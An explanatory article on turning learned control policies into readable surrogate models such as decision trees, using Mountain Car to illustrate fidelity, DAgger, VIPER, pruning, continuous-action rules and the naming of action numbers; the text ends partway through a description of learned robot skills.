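# Explaining learned control policies in words through surrogate models

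## What does it take to explain a learned control policy through a simpler model?

A control policy is a rule that determines what a controller does in each situation it can meet, such as which way it steers or how far it tilts an antenna. Engineers can write such rules by hand or have software find them through reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its rule to collect more of it. The learned rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions containing thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. Researchers therefore often fit a much simpler model, called a *surrogate*, to the network's choices and put that model into words. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found 34 works that build a surrogate for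 a policy. Half of the 34 use a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests.

An explanation drawn from a surrogate describes the surrogate, but the reader wants to know about the network. Whether the surrogate can stand in for the network depends on what the reader plans to do. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, wrote for people who work beside robots. These people may learn nothing useful from a robot's control code even if they can open it, so the system answers questions about the policy. It also helps non-experts diagnose faults. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, include a case from mobile networks, where an operator might replace a neural network that tilts antennas with readable rules and would want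 to know beforehand what would be lost. A wrong sentence probably does the most harm to an engineer looking for a fault, because the engineer would then repair the wrong part.

### A car in a valley

Mountain Car is a small standard test problem that first appeared in Andrew Moore's 1990 PhD thesis. A car with a weak engine sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documentation gives the full specification of a widely used software version.

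The *state*, meaning the information the agent has at one moment, consists of two numbers: the car's position, from -1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity, from -0.07 to 0.07, where a negative velocity means movement to the left. The agent has three *actions*: 0 pushes left, 1 gives no push and 2 pushes right. At each time step the simulator updates the state like this:

```
new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
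new position = position + new velocity
```

The car starts at rest at a position between -0.6 and -0.4. An episode ends when the car reaches position 0.5 or after 200 steps. The *reward* is -1 for every step, so the *return* (the total reward over an episode) is minus the number of steps, and a better policy reaches 0.5 in fewer steps.

The task is awkward because the engine can change the car's velocity by only 0.001 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025. At position 0, partway up the right slope, a car at full push to the right still loses 0.0015 of velocity per step. It has to back up the left slope first and gain speed on the way down.

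A *policy* for this task is any function that takes the two numbers and returns 0, 1 or 2. A neural-network policy typically computes a score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. One published example, Hugging Face's *DQN Agent playing MountainCar-v0*, is a deep Q-network, so each score estimates the expected return after that action. With two inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units each and three outputs, it has 67,331 adjustable numbers.

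A policy with only two inputs can at least be drawn as a map. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) plotted 10,000 states from 92 successful runs of their own Mountain Car policy and coloured each by the action chosen. The three colours mix in the lower part of the map, and no short description fits all the states there. Most policies of practical interest have far more than two inputs, so they can't be drawn this way.

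### A tree with three leaves

The tree below is a made-up example, not one fitted to a trained network. It is simple enough to keep in mind all at once. A *leaf* is an end point of the tree that assigns one action to a region of states.

| Leaf | Velocity | Position | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-swing leaf | at most 0 | above -0.9 | 0 (push left) |
| Edge leaf | at most 0 | at most -0.9 | 2 (push right) |
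| Right-swing leaf | above 0 | any | 2 (push right) |

The tree is quite a sensible controller. Two of its leaves push the car the way it is already going, which builds momentum. The edge leaf is an exception, but it is sound because a car at rest at -0.9 is already high enough to reach the flag with one unbroken push to the right, without a longer run-up. Trees fitted to real networks contain similar rules. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) describes a Mountain Car leaf for a car drifting towards the left hill at very low speed. The highest-valued action there is to push right, which the paper explains by noting that the car has almost stopped on the left and can now build momentum the other way.

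Take a car at position -0.7 with velocity -0.02. Is the velocity at most 0? Yes. Is the position above -0.9? Yes again, so the state lands in the left-swing leaf, and the tree returns action 0. Those two tests are the state's *decision path*. To get a sentence, someone attaches a phrase to each test ("the car is moving left", "the car has not reached the far left") and a phrase to the action number ("push left"). A test with a phrase attached is a *predicate*. Joined together, they give:

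*The car pushes left because it is moving left and has not reached the far left.*

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same steps, from policy to tree to decision path to text, but a language model writes the text.

### One decision or the whole policy

The sentence about the car at -0.7 is a *local* explanation because it accounts for one action in one state. A *global* explanation describes the whole policy, and for this tree it would need to cover all three leaves: "When the car is not moving right, it pushes left until it nears the left edge and then pushes right; when it is moving right, it pushes right." Saulières cites an earlier survey, by Puiutta and Veith, that sorts explanations this way. Other surveys use other categories, and the field has not agreed on one scheme.

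A local explanation gives the policy's action in one state, and anyone with access to the network can check that action by feeding the network that state. A summary of the whole policy is a much broader claim, because it has to hold for every state, including those the car has never visited.

Readers tend to take local explanations as general rules. Terra and colleagues point out that people who read that a condition goes with an action may assume the action will follow whenever the condition holds. For example, the sentence above could be shortened to "the car pushes left because it is moving left". This is acceptable as an explanation for the car at -0.7, but as a general rule it fails at -0.95, where the same tree pushes a left-moving car to the right.

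Readers also infer purposes from a decision path. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated search-and-rescue agent whose path tests only whether rooms remain unexplored, although rubble is in view. They infer that the agent's current purpose is to explore. That seems a fair guess, but they also note that a decision tree does not explicitly model causes, so readers are inferring a purpose that the tree does not represent.

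### Where error enters

Between the network and the reader there are three steps, and each can introduce a mistake of its own.

A surrogate's *fidelity* is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the network unnecessary, so some disagreement comes with the method. Dhebar and colleagues built a readable decision tree for Mountain Car that reaches the flag in 99.8% of episodes but picks a different action from the network in about 8.1% of states. In those states, an explanation read off the tree would misreport the network's action.

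The disagreement can also follow a pattern that makes a description of the simpler model misleading about the policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a tree to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree's forces closely matched the network's on recorded states. But when the tree controlled the cart by itself, it switched the force rapidly back and forth, whereas the network had applied a smooth, damped force. It would therefore be wrong to say that the network keeps the pole up by jerking the cart from side to side, even though the tree does.

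**From action numbers to words.** The network outputs 0, 1 or 2, and nothing in it links 0 to "left". That link comes from documentation or from whoever typed the list of names. If that person swaps the names of 0 and 2, every sentence about those actions will name the wrong one. The swap doesn't change the tree or its fidelity, which is measured by comparing the tree's action numbers with the network's.

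Even a correct name for an action can mislead out of context. Dhebar and colleagues correctly describe action 0 as decelerating along the positive x-axis. The shorter description "the car decelerates" is wrong when the car is rolling left, because a push to the left adds to its speed.

The example sentence contains a small error in translating the tree into text. It uses "the car is moving left" for the tree's test "velocity at most 0", which also includes a car standing still. Every episode starts with the car standing still, so "the car is moving left" is false at that moment, but the tree still sends the state to the left-swing leaf.

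Adding a claim to an explanation does more damage than phrasing it loosely. A writer who wants the sentence to sound complete might end it with "in order to speed up", but the tree contains no purposes, so this one comes from the writer. For the car at -0.7, the update equation changes the velocity from -0.02 to about -0.0197. The car is slowing even as it pushes, because gravity is stronger than the engine there. Without the push, it would slow to about -0.0187.

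Language models can easily omit information or add unsupported claims. Terra and colleagues tried three language models for turning summarised policy data into text, but the models left out part of the information, so the researchers went back to a fixed template. In participant studies, Zhang and colleagues observed that laypeople struggle to recognise hallucinated facts, which are statements that the model's input does not support. A template avoids hallucinated facts, but if the tree is wrong or a label is swapped, the error will still appear in the text, in grammatical sentences.

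### Two ways to be faithful, and one way to be convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

For a control policy, it helps to split "faithful" once more. An explanation is *faithful in behaviour* if it correctly states what the original policy does, and *faithful in reasons* if it names the features that actually drive the policy's choice. The second is harder to establish, as the edge leaf shows. A car rolling up the left slope slows as it climbs, and has often nearly stopped by the time it passes -0.9. If a network responded to the low speed and ignored the position, the explanation "The car pushes right because it is near the left edge" would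 get the action right in nearly every state the car visits but the reason wrong in all of them. One could test for this by placing the car at -0.95 with a fast leftward velocity, a state it seldom reaches on its own, and checking whether the network still pushes right.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction for driving policies that write out their reasoning before they act. An observer can assess behavioural faithfulness from recorded text and actions by checking whether the text fits the scene, its steps follow from one another, and the manoeuvre matches. Mechanistic faithfulness requires an intervention. If an experimenter replaces "lane keeping" in the policy's text with "turn right", the planned trajectory has to turn right. They show that consistent text is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic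 faithfulness, since a policy could write consistent text and compute its action by a route that bypasses the text.

That test has no direct counterpart for a surrogate. The sentence about the car at -0.7 plays no part in the network's computation, so editing it doesn't change the network's output. The experimenter has to change the state instead, as with the fast car at -0.95.

A plausible explanation is easier to produce than a faithful one. "The car keeps pushing right because the flag is on the right" is plausible but false of every policy that reaches the flag, because a constant push to the right from any of the starting positions leaves the car rocking in the valley. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes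 the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They do not expect any explanation to be faithful everywhere, and would rather ask how faithful it is and on which inputs. In Mountain Car, faithfulness could easily differ from leaf to leaf. A network might push right in almost every state of the right-swing leaf and in only half the states of the edge leaf, yet the sentences written from the two leaves would be worded with equal confidence.

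## How is a decision tree fitted to a trained policy?

The simplest method, called *behavioural cloning*, is to train the tree to imitate the network. An engineer runs the network for some episodes and logs each state with the action number the network returned, which becomes that state's *training label*. An ordinary tree-fitting program then builds a tree that predicts the labels from the states.

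The usual fitting algorithm is CART, which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the logged states in one group and looks for the single test that best separates them by action. It compares tests by how mixed the resulting groups are, often measured by Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the actions. Suppose a Mountain Car log holds 100 states, 60 labeled "push right" and 40 labeled "push left". The impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. The test "velocity at most 0" might split them into 45 states with 38 left pushes and 55 states with 53 right pushes. The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is then about 0.16.

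CART compares that result with the results for all other thresholds on velocity and position and keeps the best test. It then repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a limit on depth or on the number of leaves. Each leaf takes the most common label among its states. If the tree above stopped after one test, its first leaf would return "push left" for all 45 states, including the seven in which the network pushed right.

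### Mistakes that lead off the log

The log contains only states that the network reached. Once the tree is in control, one wrong action can take the car to a state the network never reached, where the tree has no data and is likely to err again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a copy that errs in a share ε of the logged states can make up to T²ε mistakes over an episode of T steps. This is because the chance of a first mistake is at most Tε, and after it all T steps could go wrong. For a 200-step episode and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows 40 expected mistakes, compared with 0.2 if the error rate stayed the same as in the log.

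This is a worst case, and a controller can make some mistakes on Mountain Car and still succeed. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) reports solving the task with a CART tree three tests deep, fitted to logs alone. The same method failed at every depth up to ten on Lunar Lander, where a craft described by eight numbers has to land gently. It also failed on a task where a pendulum has to be swung upright and kept there. A good controller swings the pendulum up quickly and then holds it in place, so its log contains mostly near-identical states and few examples of the swing-up.

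### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to a tree, it works like this:

1. Run the network, log its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree control the simulator and record the states it reaches.
3. Feed those states to the network and record the network's actions as labels. The tree's own actions don't enter the data.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones and fit a new tree to everything.
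5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever tree did best in validation.

Suppose the first Mountain Car tree stops backing up too early, so the car stalls halfway up the right slope. The network never stalls there, so its log doesn't include that state. One round of DAgger adds that state to the data, along with the action the network would take there.

Ross and colleagues prove that one of the policies DAgger produces has an extra cost of roughly uTε, where ε is now measured on states the copies themselves reach and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. If recovery is easy, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if a mistake is irreversible, as when a balanced pole falls over, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The proof also needs a learner with mathematical properties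 that decision trees lack, so for trees DAgger is a well-motivated heuristic.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 simple policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small neural networks, to existing networks. DAgger gave higher returns than behavioural cloning on both classic control problems and simulated robots.

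### Which states should the tree learn from?

One could also query the network at random states, without driving. Engelhardt and colleagues compared three ways of collecting 30,000 samples: logs alone, random points in a box somewhat larger than the region the network visits, and an iterative scheme very close to DAgger. In each round, the iterative scheme fits ten trees, picks the one with the highest return and has the network label states from that tree's episodes. Combined with slanted splits, which test a weighted sum of several features, it was the only method to solve all seven tasks with trees of at most ten levels.

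Random sampling did badly on Mountain Car because the network behaved strangely in some regions of states it never reaches. In one of these, it pushes right while the car is on the right-hand side and moving left at speed. Trees fitted to random points learned this strange behaviour too and needed five levels to solve the task, while trees fitted with the iterative scheme needed one.

The strange patches are clutter to someone who wants a good controller, but they are what the network does in those states. An engineer worried about a car starting from an unusual position would want to know about them. A tree fitted only to visited states will still return an action in unvisited ones, because its leaves cover the whole state space, but that action is not based on evidence of what the network does there.

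Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, raise the opposite worry about DAgger, that it adds some states the network would never encounter, and these still influence where the tree places its tests. Because the number of leaves is limited, the tree may describe the network's ordinary behaviour less accurately to cover states reached only through the tree's own mistakes.

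### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. In many tasks most of them hardly matter and a few are disastrous, and Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built VIPER to take advantage of this. VIPER uses the network's estimates of future reward. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return when the network chooses that action too. Each state gets the weight

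```
weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s,a) over all actions a
```

which is the cost of the worst possible action there. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before each fit it draws a new training set from the collected pairs, picking states in proportion to their weights. CART itself stays as it is.

Here are two Mountain Car states with invented values. In the *coasting* state, the car is about to reach the flag with more speed than it needs. In the *marginal* state, it has barely enough speed and will roll back and need another swing unless it is pushed.

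| State | Q, push left | Q, no push | Q, push right | Network's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting | -6 | -5 | -5.1 | no push | 1 |
| Marginal | -52 | -40 | -12 | push right | 40 |

Suppose the data contain the coasting state 90 times and the marginal state 10 times, and the tree is so small that both land in one leaf. An unweighted fit labels the leaf "no push", which matches the network in 90 of the 100 cases and loses 28 steps in each of the other 10. In VIPER's training set, the marginal state makes up about 82% of the draws (400 out of 490), so VIPER labels the leaf "push right". That loses a tenth of a step in each coasting case and nothing in the marginal ones, but it matches the network in only 10 of the 100 cases.

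VIPER's leaf is clearly better for controlling the car but worse for describing the network, because "the car pushes right near the flag" is false of the network in nine cases out of ten. A larger tree would remove the conflict by giving the two states separate leaves, so the problem is worst in the small trees that people can read. Bastani and colleagues prove a version of the same point in a constructed corridor, where a policy that differs from the best one in a single step earns no reward, while another that differs in almost every step earns nearly all of it.

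Their results from 2018 show how much the weighting saves. In the video game Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, they looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score:

| Score | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A decision tree needed three nodes to balance a pole on a cart. To control the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 9,757 nodes and earned a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

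A tree can match the network's score and still behave differently. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree matched the network's maximum score of 250, but an automatic checker then found a flaw in the tree that the network did not have. From one starting position near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball.

VIPER's weight also doesn't depend on which wrong action the tree takes. In the marginal state, the weight is based on the worst action, a left push, although the unweighted leaf made the less harmful error of not pushing. Li and colleagues therefore included the loss from every action in the tree's splitting rule. On Pong, with trees of at most 80 nodes, their method scored about as well as VIPER but visited states much more like the network's. A statistical distance between the states visited by the tree and those visited by the network was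 0.087 for their method and 0.34 for VIPER.

### What access each method needs

An auditor who receives a file of logs can't run DAgger, and a company that owns the network can run anything. The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Needed from the original policy | Simulator needed for the tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | logged states and actions | no |
| Li and colleagues' method | the same, plus a value for every action | no |
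| DAgger and iterative sampling | answers to new queries | yes |
| VIPER | answers to new queries, plus a value for every action | yes |

This weighting needs action values, which are not always available. A deep Q-network computes them, but Kohler and colleagues point out that PPO, a widely used training method, produces networks without a Q-function. In such cases, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weight is about 4.6 if the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and about 0.3 if they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. This measures the network's confidence, which may be a poor guide to how much the choice of action matters, since a network could be very confident even when the choice makes little difference.

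Fitting a tree without collecting new states can make it play much worse. When Li and colleagues stopped VIPER from collecting states from the tree's own games, the tree's Pong score fell from 21.0 to -7.6.

### Size against performance

A tree with 769 nodes is too large for people to read in full. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always look up the rules behind a single action of a VIPER tree, but a person can't work through a deep tree by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are also larger than they need to be for their performance.

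Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code, then measure two kinds of reading effort. They use the time needed to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the size of the code as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees do well on computation time because only one path is active at a time, but a small neural network can have smaller code than a tree with a similar number of parameters. So a large tree might still yield short explanations of single decisions even when the whole tree can't be usefully summarized.

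They find no general rule for how much return a policy loses when it is made simpler. A small neural network gave the best compromise on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong. Simpler policies sometimes earned just as much return, and only fairly simple ones solved Pong. The number of state features mattered a great deal. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, with 20 features, and the half-cheetah, with 17, but none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180.

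Another approach is to fit a large tree and then cut it back. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts from trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On simple tasks, the trees scored close to the networks they were fitted to. On Mountain Car, for example, the tree scored -102 and the network -101. On the half-cheetah, the tree scored only 5,023 and the network 8,898. The Mountain Car tree grew to as many as 340 leaves, although Engelhardt and colleagues solved the same task with a single slanted test. CART keeps adding tests as long as they reduce the mixture of labels, whether or not they help the car reach its goal.

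Ringer and Tokic merge sibling leaves that hold the same action, which doesn't change the tree's behavior. Their other cuts do change it. They can limit the tree's depth or stop splitting groups that are already nearly uniform. Their most elaborate method counts how often each node is used while the tree runs, removes the least-used nodes in batches, and replays the task. If the return has dropped too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing half of it, because some rarely used nodes are vital.

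On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power, the full tree of 1,024 leaves kept 89.8% of the network's return. At 121 leaves it kept 51.9%, and at 32 leaves it kept 78.4%. The scores behind these averages vary widely, so some of this rise and fall may be noise, but a smaller tree is evidently not always a worse controller.

The pruned tree may still be a worse description of the network, because Ringer and Tokic accept or reject each cut by its effect on return and don't measure agreement with the network. Pruning can remove a branch that correctly recorded what the network does, either because the tree rarely uses it or because the task goes just as well without it. An engineer looking for a rare fault might need that branch. Some trees also outscore their networks. On the standard Lunar Lander, Ringer and Tokic's unpruned tree averaged 233 and the network 149. This helps anyone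 who wants to use the tree, but a tree that scores so much higher must behave differently from the network.

### Continuous actions

Many controllers output a continuous value rather than choosing from a list of actions. In the continuous version of Mountain Car, for example, the policy returns a force anywhere between -1 and 1. An ordinary tree holds one fixed number per leaf, so it needs many leaves to approximate a smoothly changing force well.

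*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) puts a small linear formula in each leaf instead. It first runs the network and clusters the states it visits, so that crowded regions don't dominate. It then samples new points around the cluster centres and queries the network at each one. To place a split, it tries many random slanted boundaries, fits a separate formula on either side, and refines the most accurate candidate if the error is still too large. Afterwards it drops features that contribute little and merges neighbouring regions when a single formula fits both. A DAgger-style loop adds states where the surrogate's action is far from the network's and stops when a new round lowers the return.

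In their Mountain Car example the whole surrogate comes down to two rules, with position x and velocity v rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

```
Rule 1: force = 0.8x + 0.4
Rule 2: force = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9
```

The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so one rule pushes right and the other pushes left. The slanted boundaries determine which rule applies. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that these two rules perform as well as the network.

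With continuous actions, exact agreement is too strict a test, so ORCAID is evaluated by the average squared difference between the surrogate's action and the network's. It had a lower error than an ordinary tree on seven of nine tasks. On Mountain Car the errors were close (0.017 and 0.020), but ORCAID's model had a size of 24, counting conditions and coefficients, compared with 185 for the tree. ORCAID's advantage is compactness more than fidelity, because Cubist, an older method that also puts linear formulas into rules, was more accurate than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks, though always with a larger model.

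The same results show that action error and return are only loosely connected. On a task with two linked poles, ORCAID and Cubist both had an error of 0.012, but ORCAID kept all of the network's return and Cubist kept 69%. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, an ordinary tree's error was only slightly higher than ORCAID's (0.056 against 0.051), but it kept 17% of the return, compared with 89% for ORCAID. Small errors can build up over an episode, and their effect depends on the states in which they occur.

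Compact rules can still be hard to put into words. "Velocity at most 0" easily becomes "the car is not moving right", but one of ORCAID's boundaries for a swimming robot uses a weighted sum of five angles and speeds, which no everyday phrase describes. Engelhardt and colleagues acknowledge that slanted splits in general have this problem, since adding different physical quantities has no direct physical meaning. To see which quantities matter, they vary each weight in turn and measure how the return changes. In their one-test tree for pole balancing, the pole's angle mattered most and the cart's velocity could be removed entirely. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate readability, and ORCAID was rated above ordinary trees on most tasks. They left a study with human readers for later.

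### Images

All of these methods assume that each input means something by itself, but a single pixel in an image doesn't. An Atari frame has 33,600 pixels, and an ordinary test in a tree compares one of them with a threshold. When the ball moves slightly, different pixels light up, so a tree would need separate branches for each position of the ball, and more for each position of the paddle. Even a tree that played well would produce explanations like "the paddle moves up because pixel 9,214 is bright".

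Researchers get around this by giving the tree a different input. Bastani and colleagues' Pong network takes images as input, while their tree takes a few numbers extracted from those images, such as the positions and velocities of the ball and the paddle. Kohler and colleagues similarly replace frames with lists of objects. The resulting tests are easy to put into words, but the researchers chose the features in them. If the tree's explanation is "the paddle moves up because the ball is moving up", the action may well be right, but the network never received the ball's velocity as an input, and a close match between the tree's actions and the network's doesn't show that the network computes anything like it.

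## How do numbered actions get names?

Every tree described so far ends in action numbers. To turn a leaf into a sentence, someone has to name its action. Researchers call this "labelling", but they also use that word for recording the training labels, which are action numbers such as 0. A *symbolic label* is the phrase that replaces the number in an explanation, such as "push left".

Querying the network again can check a training label, but not a symbolic label such as the name given to action 0. Checking that name requires observing what the simulator or robot does when it receives 0.

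### Correct training labels with nothing to say

"Labeling" in the title of *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) refers to training labels. The paper extends SILVER, an earlier method for tasks with two actions and a handful of features, to Atari games with up to 18 actions.

SILVER relies on Shapley values, which divide a policy's output among the features of a state. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, if the features are revealed one at a time in every possible order. Suppose a Mountain Car network pushes right with probability 0.2 on average, 0.3 if only the position is known, 0.7 if only the velocity is known, and 1.0 if both are. Velocity adds 0.5 when it is revealed first and 0.7 when it is second, so its value is 0.6. Position adds 0.1 when it is first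 and 0.3 when it is second, so its value is 0.2. The pair (0.2, 0.6) is the state's Shapley vector.

The extended method then works like this:

1. Compute a Shapley vector for each state in a sample from the policy's games.
2. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions, and find the centre of each cluster.
3. For each pair of clusters, pick the vector whose distances to the two centres are most nearly equal. The state it came from is a *boundary state*.
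4. Feed each boundary state to the policy and record the action number it returns.
5. Fit a tree or a regression formula to these states and numbers.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs of clusters, so its surrogate learns from 36 boundary states. RoadRunner has 18 actions and therefore 153 boundary states. The original SILVER did not query the policy at these states and instead inferred each label from the nearest clusters. This is risky because a cluster groups states with similar Shapley vectors and may not correspond to a single action. Indeed, one of the logistic regressions that Qian and Zhao fitted for Ms. Pac-Man has formulas for only four of the nine actions, which suggests that the policy chose only four different actions at the 36 boundary states.

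The query gives each training state the correct label, but it doesn't ensure that the surrogate agrees with the policy in other states. For one RoadRunner policy, the tree chose the policy's action in only 54.7% of states, although it earned a higher return than the policy did. A logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its policy in 82.9% of states but played badly. Even if every action number had the right name, an explanation based on the RoadRunner tree would name the wrong action in nearly half of states.

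The Ms. Pac-Man tree has a more basic problem. Its input is 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody knows what any of them stands for. One decision path ends by checking that feature 2, which is 5,753.206, is at most 6,694.608, and the leaf is labeled "class = 7". The tree's structure is readable, but we can only translate this path as "The agent takes action 7 because feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, among other things."

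Qian and Zhao tested this tree on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Participants saw game states along with the tree, worked out which action the tree would choose, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 after four trials. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, so a participant could get everything right by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what action 7 does. An answer could also count as correct in states where the policy would have chosen a different action from the tree.

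Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the boundary states in a follow-up, *ReShap*. They instead recorded the policy's action in every state it visited over 1,000 episodes, which is ordinary behavioural cloning and gives far more data. One leaf of their new Ms. Pac-Man tree holds 76,141 states, and the policy chose action 7 in about 99.7% of them. They also instructed a language model to put the decision path into words and turn the numerical logic into a reason from the game. It wrote that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This was the right answer because the model had nothing else to go on, and an explanation about ghosts would have been made up.

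They repeated the human study with 50 people, but it is unclear which tree they tested. The questions use values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which matches the scale of the earlier tree. The example path through the new tree has thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08.

One of the Ms. Pac-Man policies chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. Its surrogate tree is a single leaf that agrees with the policy in all of them. The whole explanation is "The agent always takes action 8", so what a reader can learn from it depends entirely on how action 8 is named.

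In Lunar Lander, the state consists of physical quantities such as vertical speed and rate of turn, and the four actions are engine commands. In one example, Qian and colleagues follow a path through three tests to action 2. The path translates directly as "The craft fires its main engine because it is falling faster than 0.1 and its rate of turn is at most 0.02." The path is as long as the one in the Ms. Pac-Man tree, and the method is the same, but here people had already named the features and commands.

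### Numbers that are not amounts

An action number identifies an action, as a bus number identifies a route, but some surrogates treat it as a quantity. Qian and colleagues fitted a linear regression that outputs one continuous number, which they round to the nearest action. In Lunar Lander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so an output halfway between left and right fires the main engine.

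The regression can choose the right action in a single state. In one worked example it outputs 2.02, which rounds to 2, the number for the main engine and the correct action. But it fails over whole episodes. The craft crashes, and on RoadRunner the regression keeps essentially none of the policy's return. Qian and colleagues call regression on action numbers ill-posed.

A decision tree avoids this problem because it treats the numbers as separate categories. But the explanation can still depend on the numbering if it uses Shapley values. For a policy that returns a single action per state, the formula in *ReShap* averages action numbers over possible states. Renumbering the actions would then change which features look important, even though the policy would behave the same.

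### Names from manuals and from code

For most standard test problems, the documentation lists a phrase for each action number. This is the easiest source of symbolic labels and usually a good one. The main risk is using the wrong list. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and RoadRunner has 18, so action 7 may not mean the same joystick position in both games. Using one game's list for the other could put wrong words into every explanation.

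In a simulator, it is easy to check that each action has the right name. In Mountain Car, gravity has no effect on the car's speed at the valley floor, near position -0.524. A car at rest there should have a velocity of -0.001 after one step of action 0, zero after action 1 and 0.001 after action 2. One step is therefore enough to show whether someone has swapped "push left" and "push right".

Robots seldom come with such a list, but programmers can describe the functions in a robot's control code. In Hayes and Shah's system, the programmer marks a function with a decorator, a line of code above it that lets other software record when the function runs. The programmer, who knows what the code is supposed to do, can also add a phrase describing the function. That phrase describes what the function was meant to do, though, and it stays the same when someone later changes the function or when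 a worn gripper no longer closes fully.

### Names for ranges

A controller with continuous output has no numbered actions, but an engineer can divide the output into ranges, or *bins*, and name those. In an antenna controller, for example, "tilt down" might stand for a change of about one degree.

The choice of bins determines what the explanation can express. Suppose an engineer calls any force below -0.2 "push left", any force above 0.2 "push right" and everything in between "barely push". The first of the two ORCAID rules for continuous Mountain Car, force = 0.8x + 0.4, never gives less than 0.4, so all its outputs become "push right". That name is correct, but it leaves out how the force grows as the car moves right.

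Bins also exaggerate small differences at their edges and hide larger ones within a bin. Forces of 0.19 and 0.21 get different names, while 0.21 and 1.0 get the same one. Reporting the number with the name ("pushes right with force 0.21") avoids both problems but sounds less like ordinary speech.

### Names for learned skills

Naming actions is harder for a robot arm, because the command it needs at each time step consists of several numbers and means little on its own. People describe what an arm does in larger units, such as opening a door. In *SkillTree*, by Wen, Li and colleagues, the system learns such units from recordings and then uses a decision tree to choose among them.

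In their simulated kitchen, the arm receives 60 numbers describing the scene and returns nine. The training data are 601 recordings of the arm doing various jobs. The system learns its skills as follows:

1. It cuts the recordings into segments of ten steps.
2. A neural network, the encoder, turns each segment into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space.
3. The system compares this point with a *codebook*, a table of 16 learned points, and replaces it with the nearest one. If that is entry 5, the segment counts as skill 5.
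4. A second network, the decoder, receives the current state and entry 5 and tries to reproduce the actions in the segment.
5. Training reduces the decoder's errors and pulls the encoder's points and the codebook entries towards each other.

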